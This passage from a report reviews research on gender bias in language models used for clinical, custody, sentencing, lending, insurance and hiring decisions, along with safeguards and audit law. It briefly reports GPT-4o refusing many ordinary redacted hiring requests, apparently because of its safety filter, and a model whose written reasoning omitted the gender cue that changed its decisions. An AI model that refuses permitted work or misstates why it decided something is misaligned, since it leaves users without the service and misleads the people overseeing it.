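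This skew is far larger than most of the differences between men and women in the other studies. An unnecessary assessment takes up a patient's time and may lead staff to attribute physical symptoms to psychological causes. But the label "LGBTQIA+" covers both sexual orientation and gender identity, so the overall figure may not hold for transgender patients. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes plans to pilot models in hospitals and measure their effect on real patients.

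Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*, using 500 cases and adding a version of each without any label. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed worse on several measures. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models need to be tested separately.

Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that good models can reliably use "they" or a newer pronoun in short tests that state which pronoun to use. But a scribe that has to guess will rarely choose one of these, so patients whose pronouns don't match their name or old records are the most likely to have the wrong ones in their notes. Clinicians can prevent this by telling the scribe the patient's pronouns before each visit, if they know them and remember to do it.

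## Legal, benefits, credit and insurance decisions

A model can affect a legal or financial case long before anyone decides it. Someone going through a divorce may ask a chatbot what custody arrangement to expect. A legal aid office may use a model to sort requests for help, and a caseworker may use one to summarise a benefits file or translate what an asylum seeker said. A lender can use a model to score loan applications. Huang, Shamim and colleagues write in *Beyond the Binary* that insurers increasingly use language models to help process claims, which can include recommending a payout. Researchers have also tested models by asking them to draft a sentence as a judge, but these tests don't show that any court uses models this way.

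### Translated testimony

Turkish, Persian, Finnish and Hungarian use the same pronoun for "he" and "she". So does spoken Mandarin, although the written characters differ. English usually requires "he" or "she", so a model that translates a witness's statement into English may have to attribute a gender that the witness never gave.

Suppose a witness describes an attacker in ten Turkish sentences, using the gender-neutral pronoun "o" once in each. A model translates the sentences separately and chooses "he" 80% of the time. All ten pronouns will match in about 11% of these statements. In the rest, the attacker is sometimes "he" and sometimes "she", and a reader who doesn't know Turkish may conclude that the witness saw two people or is changing the story. Even if the model chose "he" 95% of the time, about 40% of the statements would contain both pronouns.

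Translating the whole statement at once should help, because models tend to repeat a pronoun they have just seen. But if the witness mentions a sister just before the attacker, the model could wrongly call the attacker "she" throughout. This error would be harder to notice than a pronoun that changes partway through.

In some asylum cases, the claim depends on a pronoun. A man who fled because of his relationship with another man may refer to his partner in Persian as "u", which can mean "he" or "she". If the translation uses "she", the record omits the reason he needs protection.

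None of the audits in this section measured pronoun errors in translated testimony, so they can't show how often these errors occur in real hearings. An agency could find out by translating statements about people whose gender it knows, then counting how often the translation uses the wrong pronoun for someone or switches between "he" and "she" for the same person.

It should also test any later decision in each language it uses. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in English and Mandarin and found a substantially larger gender bias in Mandarin. In both languages, demographic bias appeared mainly when it was unclear from the call how serious the incident was.

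### Custody advice

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), a study of Czech custody cases by Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, tested the kind of advice a parent might get from a chatbot. (Apple's research page of the same title is a separate work.) The researchers described a divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. Each prompt gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were named either "Adam" and "Eve" or "Parent1" and "Parent2". The researchers ran each version 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

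Comparing Eve directly with Adam would be misleading, because Eve had taken parental leave and earned less. The fair comparisons are between Eve and Parent2, and between Adam and Parent1, who have the same histories. This is the average share of time that went to the parent with the problem:

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
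| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 48.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 41.6% |

Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more time than the neutral version did, but Llama gave her slightly less.

Claude's results look like extreme leniency towards mothers. When Eve had been violent towards her partner, she received 67.9% of the time, compared with 30.0% for Parent2. When she had repeatedly hurt the children, she received 66.6%, compared with 2.9% for Parent2.

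However, a mix-up over whose share the number represents could produce the same pattern. If the 67.9% was Adam's share, Eve received 32.1%, close to Parent2's 30.0%. Swapping the shares in the case of a parent who tightly controlled the children's contacts gives Eve 40.0%, against 38.4% for Parent2. GPT-5 nano's results also hint at a mix-up. For an Eve who had hurt the children, the average was 5.50 and the standard deviation 22.35. Eighteen answers of 0, one of 10 and one of 100 would reproduce both figures exactly. The 100 is more plausible as the father's share than as the mother's.

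The researchers generally didn't keep the full text of successful answers, so checking this may require rerunning the test. They call their results preliminary and report no significance tests. Until someone repeats the study, Claude's figures are weak evidence of bias.

### Sentencing and blame

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, used 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments. They told 16 models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, to act as a judge and set a prison term. In the gender test, they changed one sentence to say that the defendant was male, female or nonbinary. Their detailed results at temperature 0 include these differences between women's and men's sentences:

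| Model | Women's sentences compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11% longer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% longer |
| GLM 4 Flash | 6% longer |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 4% longer |
| GLM 4 | 3% shorter |
| Phi 4 | 3% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% shorter |

Eleven percent of a man's five-year sentence is nearly seven months. According to the paper's main text, models generally treated women more leniently when gender mattered, but four of the models in this table treated men more leniently. Two versions of Qwen2.5 favored opposite genders, so a court or law firm that had tested one model couldn't assume that a smaller version would behave the same way.

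The gender of other people in the case sometimes affected the sentence too. With Llama 3.1 8B, sentences were about 7% shorter when the prosecutor was a woman and 6% shorter when the judge was. The defendant's own gender had no significant effect in that model. Hu and colleagues tested 96 label values per model, so about ten would pass their loosest significance threshold by chance, but the p-values for these two results were well below it (0.008 and 0.001). Kumar and colleagues similarly found that a pronoun for one person can change how a model treats another.

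The swap was imperfect, and some "female" versions may still have described a man elsewhere in the file. The prompt told the model to follow the added line when the two conflicted, but the contradiction could still have affected the sentence it gave. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, which would make the models unsuitable for sentencing even without a gender gap.

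The closest tests of how models assign blame in liability disputes use everyday conflicts instead of legal cases. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), four models judged online posts about personal disputes. When changing someone's gender changed the verdict, the change favoured women more often than men in all four models. Verdicts changed more often when the researchers altered the gender of the other party than when they altered that of the post's author. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that pronouns also affected whether nine models judged a sentence "fair". Neither experiment asked the models to apply a law or weigh evidence, so the results are only suggestive about liability.

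### Loans and other choices between people

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, tested how 20 models choose between a man and a woman. In twelve scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a mortgage, asylum or primary custody of a child, and in another twelve the chosen person faced a harm, such as eviction, deportation or a harsher sentence. As in his test of CVs, Rozado invented the documents and ran each pair twice, swapping the genders the second time.

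The models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 favourable decisions. Removing the gender field but keeping the names lowered this to 54.1%. The preference was significant in all the favourable scenarios, including mortgages, asylum and custody, except the two medical ones. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. The gap was significant in only one of these, where the models more often blamed the man for a conflict in a relationship.

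If the models generally preferred women, they should also have chosen women less often for the bad outcomes, but they hardly did. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time, but this preference also largely disappeared in the unfavourable ones. Perhaps the documents about layoffs and crimes made one person clearly more deserving of the outcome, which left fewer close cases in which gender or order could affect the choice. Rozado could test this by checking how often each model picked the same document after the swap.

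The forced choice is realistic for custody, where a court compares two parents, but less so for mortgages, where a lender can approve both applicants or neither. Vohra and Ravikiran tested lending more realistically, giving five newer models 12 credit files under 40 pairs of names. They found no significant gender difference in ratings, approvals or rankings. Their rankings allowed ties, and only the names signalled gender, which may explain why they didn't find the preference Rozado found. But 12 files is a small sample, and the ranking test could have missed differences smaller than about 0.13 places.

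*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025), an older immigration experiment, also found little effect of gender. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants, and gender was among the least influential of nine attributes. GPT-4 rejected almost everyone who had previously entered the country without authorisation, so gender could make little difference in those cases. The experiment provides less evidence about close cases, and both models are now obsolete.

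### Insurance claims

Huang and colleagues at UNSW Sydney and McGill University released their study of car insurance in July 2026. They used 1,388 claims from a public dataset, each with a photograph of the vehicle and details of its value and cover. They asked six models to rate the damage, decide whether the claim was eligible and calculate the payout.

The researchers set the gender field to "Male", "Female", "Non-binary" or "Not Specified". They also varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor, respectively) and a written description of the accident. This gave 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations in total.

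Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant differences. The other three models produced nine, of which eight concerned the payout:

| Model | Name given | Description given | Higher payout | Lower payout | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Women | $157 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Nonbinary | $142 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not specified | Women | $288 |
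| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not specified | Nonbinary | $242 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not specified | Men | $147 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Men | Women | $128 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | Nonbinary | Men | $236 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Not specified | Men | $136 |

The ninth was in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found 91.2% of nonbinary claimants eligible and 89.4% of those with no gender specified.

Eight of the nine differences Huang and colleagues found involve nonbinary claimants or those who don't specify a gender, so a test limited to men and women would have missed most of the gaps. Huang and colleagues conclude from this count that bias is concentrated among these two groups, but the study doesn't show that they face more bias than men or women do. Five of every six comparisons involved at least one of the two groups, so seven or eight of the nine differences would have involved them if the differences had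 fallen at random.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o responded to the name "Taylor" rather than to the missing gender. Six of the nine differences favoured claimants with no specified gender, and in all six the prompt included that name. None of these differences was significant once the researchers removed the names. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that testing several names per category would separate the effect of the name from that of gender.

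The single findings for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could also be false alarms. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons separately for each model and outcome, which makes 18 sets of tests. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each set, about one of the 18 would show a difference by chance. GPT-4o's seven differences are much harder to dismiss, but that model dates from 2024.

### How the evidence compares

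The insurance study has the most convincing method of these audits because it used many cases and published its dataset, including the models' answers to every version of each case. The sentencing study used real judgments, but its models are old and did the task badly. The preference for women that Rozado found is statistically clear, but it comes from invented documents and may depend on forcing the models to choose. The custody results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

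There is even less evidence on benefits. Kearney and colleagues found some gender bias in answers to questions about US government benefits, but they tested advice, not decisions on claims. None of these studies followed real defendants, borrowers or claimants, so they can't show how many people have lost money or a case because of a model's response to gender.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

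Suppose an insurer rejects a woman's claim and she suspects that her gender played a part. The model's explanation can't settle this, so someone has to run her case again with the gender changed, which requires:

- **The complete input.** This includes the insurer's instructions, the photograph and every document the model received. GPT-4o's gap between men and women was significant only when the prompt had a name but no description, so adding a description to the rerun could hide the problem.
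- **The model version and settings.** GPT-4o showed seven significant differences and its successor GPT-5 only one. A clean result from the newer model would say little about a decision made with the older one.
- **The original output.** She also needs to know what the employee who handled the claim saw and whether they changed it.
- **A version with only the gender cue changed.** If the file never states her gender, the tester has to look for cues such as her name or a mention of her husband.

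Huang and colleagues recommend that insurers keep versioned records of their prompts and give claimants a way to contest decisions that AI supported. The insurer will usually have to run the comparison, because the claimant has neither its instructions nor its settings. (A later section covers what discrimination law and audit duties require.)

Running each version of a claim only once proves little if the model samples its answers. If the model approves the claim 50% of the time when the claimant is a woman and 90% when the claimant is a man, a tester needs about 20 runs of each version to detect the gap reliably. If the rates are 50% and 70%, the tester needs about 93 runs of each.

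A clear gap between the two versions would show that the gender cue changed her chances, which is a strong reason for a person to review the claim again. It wouldn't prove that the claim would have been paid if she were a man, since the model might have rejected that version too. If there were no gap, the model could still have relied on a proxy for gender that stayed in both versions.

Someone whose testimony went through a translation model also needs the original recording or text. If the English version wrongly uses "she" for the attacker, rerunning the decision from that version will repeat the mistake.

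## Choosing safeguards for a deployed system

A deployer can limit how a gender cue affects a decision by changing the text the model receives, the answers it may give, its internal calculations, or what happens to its output. These safeguards can conflict. For example, removing every pronoun from a patient's file may make a score fairer, but the model that writes the referral letter will then have to guess which pronoun to use.

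### Recording gender instead of guessing it

The surest way to stop a model from guessing someone's gender is to tell the model what it is. A clinic can ask patients for their pronouns at registration, and its software can pass the answers to the AI scribe before each visit. In Tang and colleagues' short tests, the better models reliably used the pronoun stated in the prompt. For standard letters, the model can write a placeholder instead of a pronoun, and ordinary software can fill in the pronoun from the record.

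Stating a person's gender can make a model's decision about them more biased. When Rozado stated candidates' gender in a separate field, the models' preference for women grew stronger. A deployer should therefore withhold gender from the step that scores the CV and send it only to steps that need it, such as drafting a rejection letter, which may require a pronoun.

Gender is sensitive information, and some people will decline to give it when asked. If the form has no option to decline, staff will fill in the field by guessing. Software can catch many errors by comparing the pronouns in each draft with those in the record.

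Not asking for gender also has a drawback, because it makes fairness harder to measure. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) therefore had to infer the missing genders from first names to measure fairness on the site. In validation, the method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people, almost always correctly, but 22.6% of the CVs in the database still had no gender assigned. It would be better to collect gender voluntarily and store it where auditors can use it but the model and the recruiters can't.

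### Removing names and pronouns

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested name redaction on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 women's and 12 men's names. On a scale from 1 to 10, five models scored the CVs 0.16 points higher on average under women's names. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of this gap in the four models that the researchers could analyse.

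The design guaranteed that result, because the name was the only difference between the versions and removing it left two identical texts. (Even then, the scores differed 17% of the time at temperature 0.) The experiment shows that the preference came from the names, but it doesn't measure how much gender a real applicant's CV would still reveal without the name.

The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the redacted requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A deployer should count refusals after introducing redaction. A plain applicant number might work better than a label that mentions a private person.

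Writing style, topics and career history can still reveal gender after redaction. Several weak clues can together be strong evidence. Suppose three independent clues are each twice as common in women's CVs as in men's. The combination of all three is then eight times as common in women's CVs (2 × 2 × 2), so if half the applicants are women, a CV with all three has an 89% chance of being a woman's.

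Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured this effect on CVs without names. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for identifying gender was 0.47 when the CV listed only languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers chose stereotyped clues, such as baking pastries for women and building custom PCs for men, so real CVs would usually reveal less.

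Anonymising a CV and rewriting it in gender-neutral language doesn't necessarily hide the applicant's gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still strongly recoverable from model-written German CVs after both steps. The clues were ordinary words such as "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented).

Some of this wording also affects salary estimates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made a woman's and a man's version of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. The estimates were 1 to 3% higher for the men's versions. For 300 of the CVs, the researchers then varied the header (name, title and pronouns) and the descriptive wording separately, testing four models in two recruiter roles each. Wording typical of men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but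 the male header did so in only four. In those four, the header accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so redacting it would have left the rest in place.

Keita and colleagues supplied the wording, which included "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Those are different jobs, so part of the pay difference may be a reasonable response to the text.

A model's ability to guess a trait also doesn't prove that the guess affects the score. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) studied ethnic background instead of gender. The models identified it from de-identified CVs about three quarters of the time, but their scores differed between groups by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Redaction takes little effort and is worth doing in hiring, but it has failed if real women and men with similar qualifications still receive different scores.

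### Shortening and standardising the context

Kumar and colleagues found that another person's pronoun can change a model's answer, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that an earlier chat can too. A deployer can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation for each case, describing only one person in each request and using a fixed template.

The deployer's own instructions also need trimming. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real CVs, using prompts that always included a warning against bias. The models showed little bias when the prompt was short. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women and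 Black candidates. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference. A deployer therefore can't find the harmful lines just by reading the prompt and has to remove one part at a time, repeating the paired test each time.

The text worth removing from the context is whatever has no bearing on the decision, since relevant detail can help. In the Bocconi study, details of education and experience reduced the gender differences in the CVs that models wrote. If harmless rewording still changes many more decisions than rerunning the same text does, standardising the context hasn't worked.

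### Allowing "unknown" and ties

Adding an "unknown" option removed nearly all the guesses in some of the tests described earlier, though abstention rates varied widely between models. Every later step in the system also has to accept "unknown", because a database that converts it to a default of "male" undoes the abstention.

Chen and Xiao let models answer "cannot determine" and gave them only faint cues to ethnic background, but the models often named a group anyway. A deployer should also check that the model doesn't answer "unknown" when the record states the person's gender, and expect some extra work following up on the unknown answers.

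The same principle applies to choosing between candidates. Chen and Xiao compared CVs that were identical except for a section on activities and interests. When they prohibited ties, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Much of it had come from the order of the CVs and a preference for the one with more content.

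An employer with one vacancy still has to break the tie. It should use a job-related criterion or draw lots, since asking the model again without the tie option would bring the problem back.

### Fairness instructions

Telling a model to be fair takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it works is poor. In the Bocconi study, for example, asking the model to be neutral hardly changed the scores.

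In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo tested two additions to a hiring prompt: an instruction to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, and a request for a reason with each answer. They sent 120 real CVs under varying names or pronouns to seven models and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Without the additions, the models generally rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but most offered them less money.

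Neither addition reduced bias reliably. Asking for a reason also made the models 15 to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so a deployer who adds that request has to recheck the overall selection rate as well as the gap.

The study measures bias as 1 minus a p-value, which makes its results hard to interpret. A p-value reflects the strength of the evidence for a gap more than the gap's size. With 3,000 decisions for each gender, hiring rates of 60% and 40% would give a bias score of 1.000, and rates of 52% and 48% would give 0.998. So an instruction could shrink the gap by four fifths and barely change the score. The study also began as a 2024 thesis, and models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 are now obsolete.

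Hoffstedde and colleagues provide better evidence on newer models. They told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that chance could explain. At the favourable end of the 95% range, the instruction would have removed about two fifths of the gap. They tried only one wording, so another may work better.

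Asking for explanations didn't reliably help in Tan and colleagues' test of 18 models either. The average disparity between groups rose slightly, although it fell in some models.

### Consulting a copy that can't see the cue

A person who has read an applicant's name can't un-read it, and instructions to ignore a name may fail in models for a similar reason. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They first recorded each model's answer when the text gave no gender or race. Then they added that information and measured how far the answer moved, in log-odds:

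| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and race, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore gender and race | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 1.34 in log-odds would turn an even chance into about 79%, but log-odds don't show how many decisions changed. The interventions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but all of them moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Some of that extra distance may come from adding any instruction at all.

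Christian and Mazor's alternative is self-blinding, in which the model can send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the person's gender, and read the copy's answer before giving its own. When the researchers supplied properly blinded answers, both models mostly adopted them. Their decisions came closer to the blind ones than they did under any instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

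The models were much worse at doing the blinding themselves. They consulted a copy of themselves in only 24 to 30% of cases when told to ignore gender and race, and almost never when told not to discriminate. The redacted text also contained gendered pronouns in 18 to 33% of GPT-4.1's requests to its copy and 65 to 78% of Qwen's, depending on the instruction.

It is therefore safer to have ordinary software redact the case and make the second call every time. The method is then mostly redaction with extra computation and delay, and the copy still receives any proxies for gender left in the text. It is most useful when the main model must be given the person's gender for another reason, such as writing them a letter. It also leaves a record of the redacted text, the blind answer and any case in which the main model overrode that answer. Frequent overrides in favour of one gender would be a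 clear warning of bias.

### Running both versions and averaging

Suppose a model selects an applicant with a probability of 0.70 when the CV says "he" and 0.60 when it says "she". The deployer runs both versions of every CV, whatever the applicant's gender, and averages the results:

(0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65

A man and a woman with this CV now have the same 65% chance. If the model answers only yes or no, the deployer can pick one of the two answers at random, which also gives a 65% chance. If the model gives scores, averaging the two before applying the cutoff makes the outcome less random.

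This safeguard works with any model, including one the deployer can use only over the internet. It also avoids the weakness of a fixed correction, because it calculates a separate correction for each case. The equality follows from the arithmetic, but 0.65 may still be the wrong chance for this applicant.

The computing cost doubles. Comparing two candidates side by side takes four runs, since the deployer has to swap both the genders and the order. (Tan and colleagues averaged over both orders for the same reason.)

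Averaging the two probabilities does not remove the effect of proxies for gender. If a career break lowers both probabilities by 0.20, to 0.50 and 0.40, everyone with a break gets 0.45. The rule treats men and women with breaks alike, but the reduction affects more women because more women have breaks. To prevent this, the deployer has to remove the dates or stop the break from counting.

The swap can also miss cues, such as a mention of a women's football team. A tester can check for this by asking a model to guess the applicant's gender from the swapped texts. If the guesses tend to match the original gender, the swap is incomplete. Where simple redaction works, it takes less computation than averaging. Averaging is better when redaction causes refusals, or in languages where removing gender makes the text unnatural.

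### Editing the directions that carry gender

An and colleagues measured how feminine a name is to a model by its position along one direction in the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks used such a direction to change the model's behaviour. They took the difference between the average activations for texts about men and texts about women, adjusted its scale, and then moved every activation to the midpoint:

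edited activation = activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

If activations for men's texts average 6 along the direction and those for women's texts average 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit subtracts 1.5 from an activation at 5.5 and adds 1.5 to one at 2.5, so both end at 4. Their components at right angles to this direction stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for every token in every layer, for gender and race together.

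The researchers calculated the directions from short invented scenarios, then tested the method on real CVs with the realistic company details. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also reduced a racial bias from the name of the applicant's college, which redacting personal names would not have removed. A penalty for the career break itself could remain, because the model could apply it without using its representation of gender.

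The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It requires access to the model's internals, so deployers can use it on open models but not on models they rent through an ordinary interface. It also requires specialist staff to recalculate the directions for each new model.

Later work gives reasons to check the results closely. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) pushed the activations of Llama 2 7B towards the other gender and trained new probes to recover the original one. The probes recovered it 78.1% of the time before any edit and 89 to 99% of the time after the older methods. After a new nonlinear method, they recovered it 63.3% of the time, but accuracy in identifying the person's profession fell by 6.7 points. These figures don't show that Karvonen and Marks's method fails, because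 that method moves both genders to the same point instead of swapping them. A perfect swap would still reveal the original gender, since a probe could learn the reversed mapping.

Editing too few tokens can leave bias behind. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) edited a small Gemma model using only the last token. Given "Boys are careless", the model removed the reference to boys but kept the insult, writing that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility.

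Edits can also change unrelated behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one behaviour often changed others. The similarity between two steering directions was a poor predictor of which behaviours would change, but another method forecast many of the effects. After an edit, a deployer should rerun its ordinary accuracy tests as well as the paired test.

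In a hospital, erasing gender everywhere could also remove information needed for diagnosis. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) explores a more selective approach, which separates the internal features that respond to a demographic group from those that drive the answer. Until someone shows that this approach works on clinical decisions, internal editing is a poor choice for diagnosis.

### Sending cases that flip to a person

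Some safeguards edit a model's output after it is written. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) tested this approach on messages. Edits that lowered one disparity score raised another when independent evaluators judged the results. Anyone who edits outputs to improve a fairness score should therefore check them with a measure that wasn't used to choose the edits.

The more common safeguard is human review, but a reviewer who sees a single decision can't easily tell whether it is biased. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. The model's explanation is little help. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Running the model again with the gender swapped lets the reviewer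 see whether the decision changes.

Most flips may be noise, as in the earlier example of a company testing 1,000 CVs. For the applicant with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the two versions would disagree 46% of the time, and identical reruns would disagree 45% of the time on average. Flipped cases are still worth sending to a person because the model's answer is unstable, but the reviewer shouldn't assume that each flip is discrimination. If the model rejects both versions because of a proxy, the case never reaches the reviewer because there is no flip.

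Reviewers can also adopt the model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants picked White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype. All the candidates were men, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to gender bias in recommendations.

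Kaya and Bogers's results from Jobindex are more encouraging. Over 27 months, its recruiters filled contact lists for 58,765 jobs. The site's recommendation system suggested candidates, and recruiters could use the suggestions or skip them. The ratio below is a woman's chance of being on the list divided by a man's:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The system's top suggestions, on jobs where recruiters used them | 0.71 |
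| Those whom recruiters contacted from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| Those whom they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted on those jobs | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted on jobs where recruiters skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |

Human review corrected part of the gender imbalance in the suggestions. Kaya and Bogers's conclusion that people and software together are fairer than people alone is less certain, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the suggestions for, and those jobs may have differed from the others. The ratio also compares all the women in the database with all the men, so the mix of vacancies affects it.

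Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Jobindex's recruiters were professionals who could search for more candidates, and the search results hid names, photos and gender. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw names, had four minutes for each choice and in some conditions received extremely biased recommendations. This suggests giving reviewers a redacted file, enough time and the freedom to consider candidates outside the model's list.

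It also makes sense for reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation made them more willing to say yes but did not change their accuracy. Independent review takes longer, which is another reason to reserve it for flips and close calls.

High agreement between reviewers and the model is a warning sign of deference but not proof, since both may be right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, while participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing advice. The second kind of figure measures influence more directly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see a prediction, and people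 who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others.

### Matching safeguards to problems

| Problem | Start with | May also help | Unlikely to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pronoun in a record | The pronoun from the record or the person, with neutral wording if it is unknown | An automatic check of each draft against the record | Averaging, fairness instructions |
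| Gap between women and men | Redaction, or averaging where redaction causes trouble | Internal editing of an open model, and removing proxies that don't matter for the job | Fairness instructions, requests for explanations |
| Arbitrary flip | A short, standard context and an average over several runs | A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's answer | Redaction alone |
| Clinically relevant sex | Separate fields for sex, anatomy and hormone treatment, passed to the diagnostic step | A clinician's review when a change of recorded sex alters the urgency | Redaction, averaging and internal editing, which can all hide information the diagnosis needs |

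## Carrying out an audit and meeting legal duties

An audit tests a system as the deployer uses it, including the instructions, the safeguards and the people who act on the output. A few laws require audits, and many more prohibit the discrimination an audit might find. None of the rules in this table explicitly requires a deployer to measure how often a decision changes when only irrelevant text changes.

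| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require a test for gender bias? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 | Yes, a yearly comparison of group averages |
| California employment regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 | No, but testing can help an employer's defence |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendments | In force since 1 January 2026 | No, but discriminatory use is unlawful |
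| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Start on 1 January 2027 | Not directly, but one exemption for hiring depends on the tool not discriminating |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, developers must look for bias, but the Act sets no measure |

### New York City's yearly audit

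Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers in New York City may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must test at least for disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another even if it applies the same rule to everyone. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool.

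The law doesn't set a passing score for audits. The city's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), says employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The usual standard is the federal four-fifths rule. In the version used in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a tool has an adverse impact if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.

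This kind of audit can't detect flips. Each applicant appears in the records once, under one gender, so the records don't show what the tool would have decided with a different gender cue. In the earlier example of 1,000 CVs, the flip rate could be anywhere from 2% to 58% and the impact ratio would still be 0.93.

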